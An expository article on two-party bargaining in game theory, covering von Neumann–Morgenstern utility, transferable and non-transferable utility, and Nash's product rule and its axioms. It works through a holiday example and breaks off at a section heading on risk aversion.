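# Bargaining between two parties who cannot pay each other: non-transferable utility and the Nash product

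## Background: two parties, their utilities and the outcomes open to them

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, two parties face a bargaining problem when both can gain from an agreement but they want different agreements. For example, an employer and a union may bargain over a contract, or a couple over where to spend Sunday. Sometimes one party can pay the other to accept an outcome it likes less. If neither can pay, the outcome they choose also determines how much each gains. The best-known rule for choosing picks the outcome with the largest product of the two gains.

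Economists knew the two-party bargaining problem as bilateral monopoly, a market with one seller and one buyer. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), they tended for years to think that the result depended on a vague "bargaining ability". In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash instead derived a single outcome from the two parties' preferences and from what happens if they fail to agree.

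### How lotteries turn preferences into numbers

Nash needed a number for how much each party values each outcome. A ranking is not enough, because many sets of numbers fit the same ranking but can order gambles differently. For example, four outcomes might be labelled 0, 2, 4 and 5, from worst to best. A coin toss between the outcomes labelled 2 and 4 averages 3, while a toss between the worst and the best averages 2.5. If the top label is 10 instead of 5, the ranking is the same, but the toss between the worst and the best averages 5, which is now the higher of the two. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, gave a reason specific to bargaining: negotiation brings out how strongly each side wants something, and a ranking does not show this.

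John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved the measurement problem in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* by using a person's preferences between lotteries, as Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Someone offers the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is 3/4, which equals the average utility of the lottery: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

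Utility, in this sense, is a number for how much a party values an outcome, built so that a lottery is worth its expected number. If pA + (1 − p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, then

u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, still three quarters of the way up, and each new number is 4u + 1, where u is the old one. Any change of the form au + b, with a greater than zero, represents the same preferences equally well. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, since each has its own zero and its own size of degree. We can learn to convert between them by reading two thermometers in the same room, but we have no comparable way to link the utilities of two people. Two travellers may both rank the cities in the same order and both switch at a chance of 3/4, although one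 loves Cardiff and the other is merely resigned to it. They would make identical choices among these lotteries, so we cannot tell from those choices alone whose unit is bigger.

Such numbers do not exist for just any preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that they exist exactly when a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two options, if only to find them equally good.
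- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, it stays so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

Continuity looks doubtful when A is death and B and C differ by only ten dollars. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, is that people do cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence faces a more serious objection. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make and that no set of utilities can fit. In one version, with prizes decided by a draw from 100 tickets, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 66 tickets pay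 $2,400, 33 pay $2,500 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. In the second choice, the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so people choose between 34 tickets worth $2,400 and 33 worth $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice implies that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. Bargaining theory relies on placing the utility of a coin toss halfway between the utilities of its two prizes, which is no longer possible for a party with preferences like these.

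### Three holidays and staying at home

Ruth and Omar want to spend a week's holiday together. They could go to the coast, to a lake or to the mountains, and if they cannot agree they both stay at home. Suppose that questions about lotteries have produced these numbers:

| Outcome | Ruth's utility | Omar's utility | Ruth's gain | Omar's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 12 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Lake | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
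| Mountains | 4 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| No agreement | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ruth's utility of 9 for the lake means that she finds the lake exactly as good as a lottery with a 7/10 chance of the coast and a 3/10 chance of staying at home.

The pair (2, 1) is the disagreement point, which gives the parties' utilities if they reach no agreement. A party's gain from an agreement is its utility from that agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. Nash set both utilities to zero at the disagreement point, so that utilities and gains are equal. This fixes the zero of each party's scale but leaves the unit arbitrary. Choosing the holiday with the largest sum of utilities is therefore unsound, because the choice would depend on the units. In the table, the lake has the largest total, with 16 against 15 for the coast and 13 for the mountains. Multiplying all of Ruth's utilities by ten does not change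 what Ruth wants, but it gives the coast the largest total, 123. Multiplying Omar's by ten instead gives the mountains the largest total, 94.

On a graph with Ruth's utility on the horizontal axis and Omar's on the vertical, the three holidays and staying at home are four separate points. Ruth and Omar can reach the points between these by agreeing to a lottery. If they toss a coin between the coast and the lake, Ruth's expected utility is halfway between 12 and 9, and Omar's is halfway between 3 and 7, which gives the pair (10.5, 5). If they choose the coast with probability p and the lake otherwise, their expected utilities are (9 + 3p, 7 − 4p). As p rises from 0 to 1, this pair moves along the straight segment from the lake to the coast. Lotteries over all four outcomes cover the four-sided figure with those outcomes at its corners. This figure is the feasible set, the set of all utility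 pairs the two can reach by agreement.

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and lotteries make the feasible set convex. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates this with a couple who cannot decide between the park and the movies and may toss a coin or let Sunday's weather decide. The parties must be able to commit to the lottery, and each must value it at its average utility, which the four conditions on preferences ensure. These averages describe the parties' positions before the toss. Afterwards, one party may have done much worse than the other. Nash accepted this, and held that a "fair bargain" could be an agreement to let chance decide who gains in the end.

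Some feasible pairs are wasteful. A coin toss between the coast and the mountains is worth (8, 6), and the lake, at (9, 7), is better for both. The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible pairs at which neither party can do better without the other doing worse. For Ruth and Omar it runs from the mountains to the lake and from the lake to the coast, with a corner at the lake. Moving from the lake towards the coast, Omar loses 4 units for every 3 that Ruth gains. Moving from the lake towards the mountains, Ruth loses 5 for every 2 that Omar gains. No choice of units makes both of these rates one for one, so this is not a case of transferable utility, in which one party receives in full whatever the other gives up.

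Allowing lotteries can also remove an outcome from the frontier. Suppose the lake is in a poor state this year and worth only 7 to Ruth and 5 to Omar. It is still on the frontier if lotteries are not allowed, because each of the other holidays is worse for one of them. But a coin toss between the coast and the mountains gives each of them one unit more than the lake, so the lake is dominated once lotteries are allowed.

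Under a looser definition, a pair is efficient unless some other pair is better for both parties. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, calls this weak efficiency. The two definitions differ only where the edge of the feasible set is horizontal or vertical, so that one party could gain without the other losing.

### What the standard model takes for granted

Both parties must accept an agreement, but either can bring about the disagreement point alone by refusing, so neither will accept a negative gain. In the case that Nash treated, neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so the disagreement point is fixed and neither can threaten to make it worse for the other.

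The model also assumes that agreements are binding. The prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters. In Narahari's version, two prisoners get −2 each if both stay silent and −5 each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one gets −1 and the other gets −10. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Without an enforceable contract, the only feasible plans are those that both would carry out voluntarily, and in this game the only such plan is for both to confess, which gives (−5, −5). An enforceable contract makes every lottery over the four combinations feasible, including the certainty of (−2, −2), so the prisoners have something to bargain about.

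Unlike the holiday example, this game raises the question of where the disagreement point comes from. Narahari offers several candidates, including the payoff each player can secure against an opponent trying to harm them, and the payoffs at an equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own) that the players would naturally expect. For the two prisoners, both candidates give (−5, −5). In other games they can differ, and then the analyst has to choose.

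Nash also assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. The last assumption is a strong one, since it means that Omar cannot get a better deal by pretending to hate the coast. Ruth already knows his utility for every outcome. Much real negotiation consists of attempts to mislead the other side about preferences, and theorists study this with separate models of bargaining under incomplete information.

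The set-up needs two more conditions. First, at least one agreement must give both parties a positive gain, since otherwise they have no reason to bargain. Second, the feasible set must be bounded and include its edge. If Ruth and Omar could get as close as they liked to some pair of utilities without reaching it, there might be no best agreement.

The model ignores everything else about the situation. Two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point must get the same solution, even if one is about a holiday and the other about a hospital. Kıbrıs calls this the welfarism axiom and notes that critics of the theory have objected to it. The objection has merit, because whether Omar needs the mountain air for an illness or merely likes the view can matter a good deal to what we think Ruth should concede, and the model reflects this difference only through Omar's utilities.

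### Predicting a bargain and arbitrating one

A bargaining rule assigns one feasible pair of utilities to every bargaining problem. It can be used to predict what two rational bargainers will agree on, or to recommend what a fair arbitrator should choose for them. According to Kıbrıs, a prediction is good if it describes real negotiations well, and a recommendation is good if it helps the parties reach a desirable agreement. If friends in Ruth and Omar's position regularly ended up in the mountains, that would count against a rule that predicts the lake, but not by itself against an arbitrator's recommendation of the lake.

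Kıbrıs attributes the predictive reading to Nash. Binmore and colleagues also adopt it, and they say that their theory has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. Nash's own wording is less clear, because he wrote both of the satisfaction that each individual "should expect to get", which can be read as a forecast, and of the agreements that the two might accept as "fair bargains".

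The ambiguity has lasted partly because the same conditions can often serve both as predictions and as advice to an arbitrator. One such condition is that the outcome lie on the Pareto frontier. As a prediction, it assumes that rational people will keep negotiating as long as both could do better. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, among others, have questioned this, since talks between perfectly rational people might still stall. The condition is much harder to fault as advice, because an arbitrator who sends Ruth and Omar somewhere they both like less than the lake helps neither of them.

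## When utility is transferable and when it is not

In the holiday example, the utility one party loses for each unit the other gains varies along the Pareto frontier. Payments can make this rate constant. If a unit of money is always worth one unit of utility to each of them, a payment of 10 from Omar to Ruth lowers Omar's utility by 10 and raises Ruth's by 10, whatever else they have agreed.

Utility is transferable (TU) when one party can give up a unit of utility and the other gains exactly one unit. The frontier of achievable utility pairs is then a straight line of slope −1. Utility is non-transferable (NTU) when no such one-for-one transfer is possible, and the frontier may bend or have corners or gaps.

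### One number or a set of possibilities

Game theorists define both models for any number of players. A coalition, written S, is any group of players who can act together. In a TU game a single number, v(S), describes what the coalition can achieve. It is the largest total utility that the members of S can secure, and they can divide this total however they like. In an NTU game the description is a set, V(S), of utility vectors. Each vector lists one utility for every member of S, and the set contains every list that S can bring about. Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, defines a TU game as the special case in which

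V(S) = {u : the sum of uᵢ over the members i of S is at most v(S)}.

The only coalitions two parties can form are each party alone and the pair. The disagreement point is given by what each can get alone, and V({1, 2}) is the feasible set. In a TU game the feasible set contains every pair of utilities on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = v({1, 2}), so one number is enough to draw it. In an NTU game we need the whole frontier.

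*Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, by Kaneko and Wooders, uses a voting example to show why a single number can misdescribe what a group can achieve when its members cannot pay each other. Three voters choose between two proposals by majority. Voters 1 and 2 each value the first proposal at 10 and the second at 0. Voter 3 values the first at 0 and the second at 15. If the voters can pay each other, they can pass the first proposal and share the total of 20 in any way. For instance, they could reach (5, 5, 10) if voters 1 and 2 each paid 5 to voter 3. If the law forbids such payments, the only possible results are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15). The total of 20 would then be misleading, because the voters could not divide it in any other way.

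Von Neumann and Morgenstern built their 1944 theory of coalitions on v(S), a single number for what each coalition S can achieve. Nash's 1950 bargaining problem was already a non-transferable utility (NTU) game, but only for two players. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (Aumann and Peleg, 1960) gave the general form for any number of players. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) explained that a single number can no longer describe what a coalition can achieve, so the theory has to use the set of utility combinations the coalition can secure for its members. Aumann required each set to be convex and to include its boundary. A coalition that can secure certain utilities must also be able to settle for lower ones, and two coalitions with no members in common must be able to achieve together whatever each can achieve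 separately.

Adding payoffs makes sense in a TU game because money puts the players' payoffs on a common scale. Without that scale, which outcome has the largest total depends on arbitrary units, as it did for the three holidays. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, likewise call adding payoffs meaningless in NTU games in general.

The voting example also shows that a TU game requires two separate assumptions, that the rules permit payments and that the players value money in the right way. Kaneko and Wooders stress that either can hold without the other. All three voters might value money in the right way but still face a law against buying votes. Two business partners might be free to pay each other any sum, but a thousand dollars may mean much more to the poorer one.

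### What transferable utility requires of preferences

The simplest preferences that make utility transferable are quasilinear. A party's utility then has the form

U(x, m) = u(x) + m,

where m is the money the party receives or pays and x is everything else in the agreement. The difference u(x) − u(y) is the most that the party would pay to have x instead of y. This amount does not depend on how rich the party is, a property that economists call the absence of income effects. It is plausible when the sums are small. Someone who would pay 20 dollars extra for a window seat would probably still pay about 20 after losing 50, but few people would pay the same for a house after losing half their savings. Kaneko and Wooders defend quasilinear utility on this ground, as an approximation for people whose incomes are large compared with the payments.

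Under transferable utility (TU), a payment lowers the payer's utility number and raises the recipient's by the amount paid. These changes are equal only because we measure both people's utilities in money. TU does not imply that the loss feels as large to the payer as the gain does to the recipient.

Quasilinear preferences are sufficient for TU but not necessary. In *Transferable utility and demand functions*, Chiappori and Gugl (2020) found the exact condition for TU in a couple who buy some goods for private use and share others, such as housing. They say a couple has TU if we can choose a utility function for each partner so that, for any given prices and total income, all efficient agreements give the same total utility. The same two functions must work at all prices and incomes.

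Let X stand for the shared goods, p for the prices of the private goods, and ρₘ for the money that partner m has for private spending. Chiappori and Gugl proved that the couple has transferable utility exactly when the most utility that m can obtain from that money is

vₘ(X, p, ρₘ) = α(X, p)·ρₘ + βₘ(X, p),

with the same α for both partners. Each extra unit of private spending therefore adds α to a partner's utility, no matter which partner spends it or how much that partner has spent already. The term β can differ between the two.

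This condition is sufficient because if one partner hands the other a unit of money, the first loses α and the second gains α, so the total stays the same. To show that it is also necessary, suppose that every efficient agreement gives the same total. Then a small payment in either direction must leave the total unchanged, so both partners must value one more unit of money equally. If the household receives extra money and one partner spends all of it, the other partner still spends the same amount and so values one more unit as before. The two values must still be equal, so the partner who spent the extra money must also value one more unit as before.

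To see how the condition affects an agreement, suppose Ruth and Omar share a house and have 100 units of money to spend. They can rent the garden for 40, which leaves 60 for private spending. Without the garden, each unit of private spending is worth 1 to either of them. With it, each unit is worth 1.5 to either of them, and the garden itself adds 12 to Ruth's utility and 6 to Omar's. Their total utility is 100 without the garden and 1.5 × 60 + 12 + 6 = 108 with it. Every division of the remaining 60 units gives the same 108, so they should rent the garden whichever of them gets most of the money. Chiappori and Gugl derive the general corollary that under TU a couple buys the same shared goods at every efficient agreement, so the two can choose the shared goods first and then bargain over the money.

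This separation fails if the partners' coefficients differ. Suppose instead that with the garden a unit of private spending is worth 2 to Ruth but still 1 to Omar, and that the garden adds nothing else. To give Ruth a utility of 100, they should rent the garden, because she then needs only 50 units and Omar has 10 left. Without it she would need all 100. To give Ruth a utility of 40, they should not rent it, because Omar would get 40 with the garden and 60 without it. The frontiers with and without the garden cross where Ruth gets 80 and Omar gets 20, so renting is better only when Ruth is to get more than 80.

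A common test in economics counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Demuynck and Potoms (2018) show in *Weakening transferable utility* that this test gives consistent answers only if the frontiers do not cross. In the garden example, where they do cross, the test can approve a change and then approve its reversal. If Ruth and Omar start without the garden at (90, 10), renting it could give them (92, 14). If they start with the garden at (40, 40), giving it up could bring them to (50, 50). TU rules out such crossings, but so do some cases of NTU.

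The condition also depends on neither party running out of money. In the version with a total of 108, Omar can get at most 96 with the garden, because Ruth then has nothing left to give him. To give Omar 98, they must do without the garden and leave Ruth with 2. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2015), in *Is utility transferable?*, therefore assume that each household member always has some of the good used for payments, and Kalai requires the players to have enough funds.

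Two older results are special cases of the theorem. If the couple has only one private good, the condition becomes the generalised quasilinear form u = a(X)·x + bₘ(X), where x is the amount of that good. If the couple shares no goods, it becomes the Gorman polar form, in which each partner's utility is α(p) times income plus a term that can differ between the two. Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, found that, apart from some technical conditions, games of market exchange have transferable utility if and only if preferences can take this form.

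The theorem's condition requires an extra ten dollars of private spending to buy the same additional goods for both partners, however much each has already spent. If Ruth would spend it on books and Omar on wine, their utility is not transferable. Chiappori and Gugl conclude that the main drawback of assuming TU is that it leaves so little room for people to differ. Since most couples differ in what they buy with extra money, TU is best seen as a simplifying assumption that is reasonable for small sums and doubtful for large ones.

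TU in their sense requires a single choice of utility functions that gives the frontier a slope of −1 in every case, so a straight frontier is not quite enough. One of their examples is a couple with identical tastes who value leisure. An hour of leisure costs each partner an hour's wage, and the frontier is a straight line for any given pair of wages. But its slope depends on the ratio of the two wages, so no single choice of utility functions works for every pair. This matters to a theorist who compares households or studies a change in wages, but not within a single bargain, where we can give any straight, downward-sloping frontier a slope of −1 by changing one party's unit of utility.

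### From free payments to no payments

The parties' ability to pay each other can fail in several ways, with different effects on the frontier:

| What the parties can do | Frontier |
|---|---|
| They can pay freely, and both value money linearly | A straight line of slope −1 |
| They can pay freely, but extra money is worth less to a party that has more | A curve |
| They can pay, but part of each payment is lost on the way | A kink at the point of no payment |
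| They cannot pay at all | Whatever shape the outcomes and lotteries give it |

*Costly Concessions* (Galichon, Kominers and Weber, 2023) covers this whole range in one framework for matching, the study of who pairs up with whom in marriage or at work. Economists in that field often reserve "non-transferable" for the case with no payments at all and call the cases in between "imperfectly transferable utility". *Matching under Imperfectly Transferable Utility* (Galichon and Weber, 2024) notes that others speak of "nontransferabilities" or "not fully transferable" utility. In bargaining theory, NTU usually covers every case except the one in the first row of the table.

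Tax is a simple way for a payment to lose value. Jaffe and Kominers, in *Taxation in Matching Markets*, consider a manager who pays a worker when the tax rate is τ, so that the worker receives 1 − τ of each unit. At a rate of one half, whichever party pays gives up 2 units for every unit the other gains, so the frontier has a kink at the point where neither pays. At a rate of zero the kink disappears and utility is transferable. At a rate of one the recipient gets nothing, which is equivalent to the parties being unable to pay each other. Dupuy, Galichon and colleagues, in an article also called *Taxation in Matching Markets*, use this property to link models with payments continuously to models without them.

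When the parties cannot use money, lotteries can partly take its place. In the year when the lake was in a poor state and dropped off the frontier, only the coast, at (12, 3), and the mountains, at (4, 9), were left, and lotteries between them gave a straight segment. Each percentage point of probability that moves from the mountains to the coast adds 0.08 to Ruth's expected utility and takes 0.06 from Omar's. If we multiply Omar's utilities by 4/3, the two changes are equal in size and the segment has a slope of −1. The chance of going to the coast then works like a currency, but only up to a limit, since Ruth cannot receive more than a certainty of the coast.

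### Dividing 100 units of cash

The opposite can also happen: two parties may have plenty of cash and still not have transferable utility. Suppose that Ruth and Omar can divide 100 units of cash and that both have a utility of zero if they fail to agree. Ruth's utility equals the amount x that she takes. Omar's utility is √(100 − x), because extra money matters less to him the more he has. The frontier is the curve on which Omar's utility is the square root of 100 minus Ruth's:

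```
Omar's utility
 10 |*
  9 |          *
  8 |                  *
  7 |                          *
  6 |                                *
  5 |                                      *
  4 |                                          *
  3 |                                              *
  2 |                                                *
  1 |                                                  *
  0 |--------------------------------------------------*
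     0         20        40        60        80       100
                       Ruth's utility
```

Suppose Ruth gives Omar one unit of cash. If he had nothing, his utility rises from 0 to 1. If he already had 99 units, it rises by about 0.05. Ruth loses one unit of utility in either case. Changing the units of utility multiplies both of Omar's increases by the same number, so the first would still be about twenty times the second. Therefore, no choice of units can make utility exchange one for one along the whole frontier.

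The curve bulges outwards, so Ruth and Omar gain nothing from lotteries here. A coin toss for the whole sum gives Ruth an expected utility of 50 and Omar 5. If Ruth instead takes 75 units and leaves Omar 25, her utility is 75 and his is still 5.

Squaring Omar's utility straightens the curve. The square is 100 − x, which always adds up to 100 with Ruth's utility, so the frontier becomes a straight line of slope −1. Ruth and Omar therefore have transferable utility by Chiappori and Gugl's definition. Their definition is ordinal, so it depends only on how each person ranks outcomes that are certain. Squaring keeps Omar's ranking because more cash still gives him higher utility.

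The squared number ranks lotteries wrongly. Omar's utility from a coin toss between all 100 units and nothing is the average of 10 and 0, which is 5. He gets the same utility from 25 units for certain, so he would rather have 40 units for certain than the toss. The squared numbers average 50 for the toss, compared with 40 for the certain 40 units, which implies that he would choose the toss. Bargaining theory needs cardinal utilities, meaning ones that also rank lotteries correctly. Squaring is not a change of the form au + b, so the bargain is still an NTU problem.

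Gugl and Leroux (2009), in *Share the Gain, Share the Pain?*, call this situation "almost transferable utility". A suitable transformation of the utilities makes the frontier straight, but the transformed numbers no longer represent the parties' utilities. As with TU, the parties' best joint decisions do not depend on how they divide the proceeds. Gugl and Leroux also show that if a group bargains by Nash's rule and its disagreement point stays fixed, any change in what the group can produce either benefits all its members or hurts them all. So if the cash rose from 100 units to 150, neither Ruth nor Omar would end up worse off.

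Kaneko and Wooders point out that if a person's ranking of riskless outcomes fits u(x) + m, their utility for lotteries must have the form φ(u(x) + m), where φ is an increasing function that captures their attitude to risk. For Omar, φ is the square root. To make φ a straight line, we must add the assumption that the person is risk-neutral in money, meaning that a coin toss between two sums is exactly as good as their average. Kaneko and Wooders justify this assumption for people who face similar bargains repeatedly and can borrow and save to even out the results. Their argument is reasonable for two firms that share the profits of a long series of small contracts, but much weaker for a couple dividing their savings in a divorce, which they will probably do only once.

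Maximizing the product of the gains gives Ruth two thirds of the cash if we use Omar's actual utility, but only half if we use its square.

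## The Nash product and the axioms behind it

Nash's rule picks the feasible pair of utilities (u₁, u₂) with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where (d₁, d₂) is the disagreement point and neither gain may be negative. This expression is the Nash product, and the pair that maximises it is the Nash point.

For Ruth and Omar's holiday, the lake has a product of 7 × 6 = 42, compared with 20 for the coast and 16 for the mountains. Lotteries do not improve on it. If they choose the coast with probability p and the lake otherwise, their gains are 7 + 3p and 6 − 4p. The product is 42 − 10p − 12p², which is largest when p is zero. If they instead choose the mountains with probability p and the lake otherwise, the product is 42 − 16p − 10p², which is also largest when p is zero.

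A convex feasible set has only one Nash point. If two different pairs of gains tied for the largest product, a fair coin toss between them would give expected gains with a larger product. For example, (2, 8) and (8, 2) both have a product of 16, but a toss between them gives expected gains of (5, 5), with a product of 25.

Nash began with four properties, called axioms, that a bargaining rule should have, and proved that only the rule of maximizing the product has all four.

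### The four axioms

The first axiom is efficiency. The rule must not pick a pair of utilities if another feasible pair is better for both parties. This is doubtful as a prediction, because strikes and lawsuits often leave both sides worse off than an early settlement would have. Nash could reply that such waste comes from bluffing and misjudgement, which he excluded by assuming that the parties know each other's preferences. But then the rule predicts well only where that assumption is roughly true.

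The second axiom, symmetry, requires Ruth and Omar to gain equally if, whenever Ruth could gain a and Omar b, Ruth could also gain b and Omar a. Nash justified this by his assumption that the two are equally good at bargaining. The axiom excludes, for instance, a rule that always gives Ruth the most she can get.

But a set of utility pairs can be symmetric even when the parties' positions are not. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) compares several problems that share a feasible set but little else. In one, two people share up to 4 dollars, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to either of them. Two dollars each seems a natural agreement. In another, the first person could get as much as 16 dollars and the second at most 4, and the first person's utility is the square root of the money. Both problems produce the same triangle of utility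 pairs, with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), so symmetry and efficiency require a utility of 2 for each person in both. In the second problem, the parties can reach this pair by giving the first person 4 dollars and the second person 2, but it is not obvious that equal bargaining skill should lead to that split.

The third axiom is independence of the units of utility. If we replace a party's utility u with au + b, where a is greater than zero, the agreement must stay the same, because the new numbers describe the same preferences. This excludes any rule that maximises the sum of the gains:

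| Outcome | Sum of gains | Sum, with Ruth's gains × 10 | Product of gains | Product, with Ruth's gains × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 12 | 102 | 20 | 200 |
| Lake | 13 | 76 | 42 | 420 |
| Mountains | 10 | 28 | 16 | 160 |

Multiplying Ruth's gains by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the lake still has the highest product. The ranking depends only on proportional changes in gains, and these changes have no units. Going from the lake to the coast multiplies Ruth's gain by 10/7 and Omar's by 1/3, whatever scales we use, and the product falls because 10/7 × 1/3 is less than 1.

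This axiom matters most when utility is non-transferable, because no common unit of money fixes how many of Ruth's units are worth one of Omar's. Adding their gains therefore requires an exchange rate that their preferences don't provide. The product of their gains is a simple objective that doesn't require one.

A rule that used only each party's ranking of the outcomes would depend even less on the numbers, but Lloyd Shapley proved that no such rule based on utility pairs can be efficient and also give both parties a positive gain, as de Clippel recounts. Nash's rule can do both because it also uses the parties' preferences between lotteries.

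Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, point out that the axiom covers more than changes in the units of utility. Suppose two people divide 50 poker chips, each of which gives its owner a 1 per cent chance of winning a dollar. By symmetry they take 25 chips each. Now suppose each chip gives the second person a 2 per cent chance instead. This doubles the second person's utilities, so the axiom requires the same division of the chips, even though the prizes have changed and the units have not. The second person is then twice as likely as the first to win a dollar. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), in *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, give a starker case. If two risk-neutral people bargain over a prize worth 1 euro to the first, Nash's rule divides it in the same way whether it is worth 1 euro or 1,000 euros to the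 second. The objection is sound, but acting on it requires comparing the utilities of different people, because a set of utility pairs looks the same whether one party's stakes have doubled or its unit has halved.

The fourth axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the feasible set shrinks but still contains the agreement the rule picked before, the rule must pick that agreement again. Nash argued that if two people regard an agreement as fair, they should be willing to rule out everything outside a smaller set that contains it. *Bargaining*, a chapter of university lecture notes, gives the intuition that an outcome becomes easier to defend as alternatives to it are removed.

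Critics have attacked this axiom more than any other. As de Clippel notes, if the lost outcomes were all very good for one party, the other can argue that the first now bargains from a weaker position. Suppose the mountains close for the season. The lake still has the largest product, so the axiom keeps Ruth and Omar there. Omar's largest possible gain has fallen from 8 to 6, and he gets all of it, while Ruth gets 7 out of a possible 10. She could reasonably ask why he should concede nothing. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the axiom in 1975 for this sort of reason.

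A milder repair is to keep the axiom only for cases where the most each party could get is unchanged. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) does this, and under the weaker axiom, closing the mountains could change the agreement. The resulting rules still maximise a product, but they first divide each party's utility by the most that party could get, and they may weight the parties differently.

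### The proof

Nash's proof shows that the four axioms leave no choice but the Nash point. It has five steps, which the holiday example can illustrate.

1. Choose convenient units. Set both utilities to zero at the disagreement point and divide each party's gains by its gain at the Nash point, so that the Nash point becomes (1, 1). For the holiday, we divide Ruth's gains by 7 and Omar's by 6. The lake is then at (1, 1), the coast at about (1.43, 0.33) and the mountains at about (0.29, 1.33). By the third axiom, this does not affect which agreement the rule picks.

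2. Show that no feasible pair has a sum above 2. Suppose that some pair (x, y) did. A lottery that gives (x, y) with probability t, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have the product 1 + t(x + y − 2) + t²(x − 1)(y − 1). The middle term is positive, and for a small enough t it outweighs the last one, because t² shrinks faster than t. The product would then exceed 1, although 1 is the largest product in the set. For example, the pair (0.2, 2) has a sum of 2.2. A lottery with a one-in-ten chance of it has a product of 0.92 × 1.1 = 1.012, so (1, 1) could not have been the maximum.

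3. Enclose the feasible set in a larger, symmetric one. Nash used a square with one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. For the holiday, a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) is enough, because no holiday is worse for either of them than staying at home.

4. Apply the first two axioms to the larger set. Symmetry requires equal gains, and efficiency requires a pair on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Only (1, 1) meets both requirements.

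5. Return to the actual feasible set. It lies inside the larger set and contains (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom the rule must pick (1, 1) here as well. In the original units, this is the lake.

Checking that the Nash product meets the axioms is easier. The product rises whenever both gains rise, and it treats the two parties alike. Rescaling either party's utility does not change which outcome maximizes the product, and neither does removing other outcomes.

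Almost half of the triangle in the third step consists of agreements that are not available to Ruth and Omar. Its corner at (2, 0) would be a holiday that gives Ruth a gain of 14 and Omar none. The proof first solves the problem for the whole triangle, and only the fourth axiom allows that solution to be applied to the agreements Ruth and Omar actually have. Someone who rejects that axiom therefore has no reason to accept the proof's conclusion. The second step also requires that a lottery between any two agreements be possible, and without lotteries the proof can fail.

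### Dropping efficiency or symmetry

Nash did not need to assume efficiency. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with the requirement that both parties gain something and derived the same rule. Suppose a rule wastes half of what the holiday offers and picks gains of (3.5, 3) instead of the lake's (7, 6). If every gain in the feasible set is then halved, the smaller set lies inside the original and contains (3.5, 3), which is half of the lake, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to pick (3.5, 3) again. But halving the gains is equivalent to changing the units, so the third axiom requires the rule to pick half of its earlier choice, (1.75, 1.5), which contradicts the first requirement.

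Roth extended this argument to every inefficient choice by shrinking the two parties' gains by different factors. The argument does not work for a rule that always leaves the parties at the disagreement point, because shrinking a gain of zero leaves it at zero. That rule meets the other three axioms, so some condition has to exclude it. The result weakens the case against efficiency, because a theorist who doubts that real bargainers use up every possible gain, but accepts that they each gain something, must now also give up one of the other three axioms.

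Dropping symmetry changes the rule itself. The other axioms then allow a whole family of rules, which maximise a weighted Nash product,

(u₁ − d₁)^α (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − α),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. According to Anbarci and Sun, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten were the first to propose these rules, in 1972. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that we can identify the rule from what it picks in one standard problem. Suppose that the two parties can divide a total gain of 1 in any way. If the rule gives the first party 0.6, then α is 0.6, and this settles what the rule picks in every other problem.

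Theorists usually interpret the weights as bargaining power, but more power does not always bring a party a better agreement. In the holiday example, the lake is at a corner of the frontier, so it maximises the weighted product whenever Ruth's weight α is between about 0.32 and 0.61. The two agree to a lottery with some chance of the coast only when α rises above 0.61.

### What risk aversion costs a bargainer

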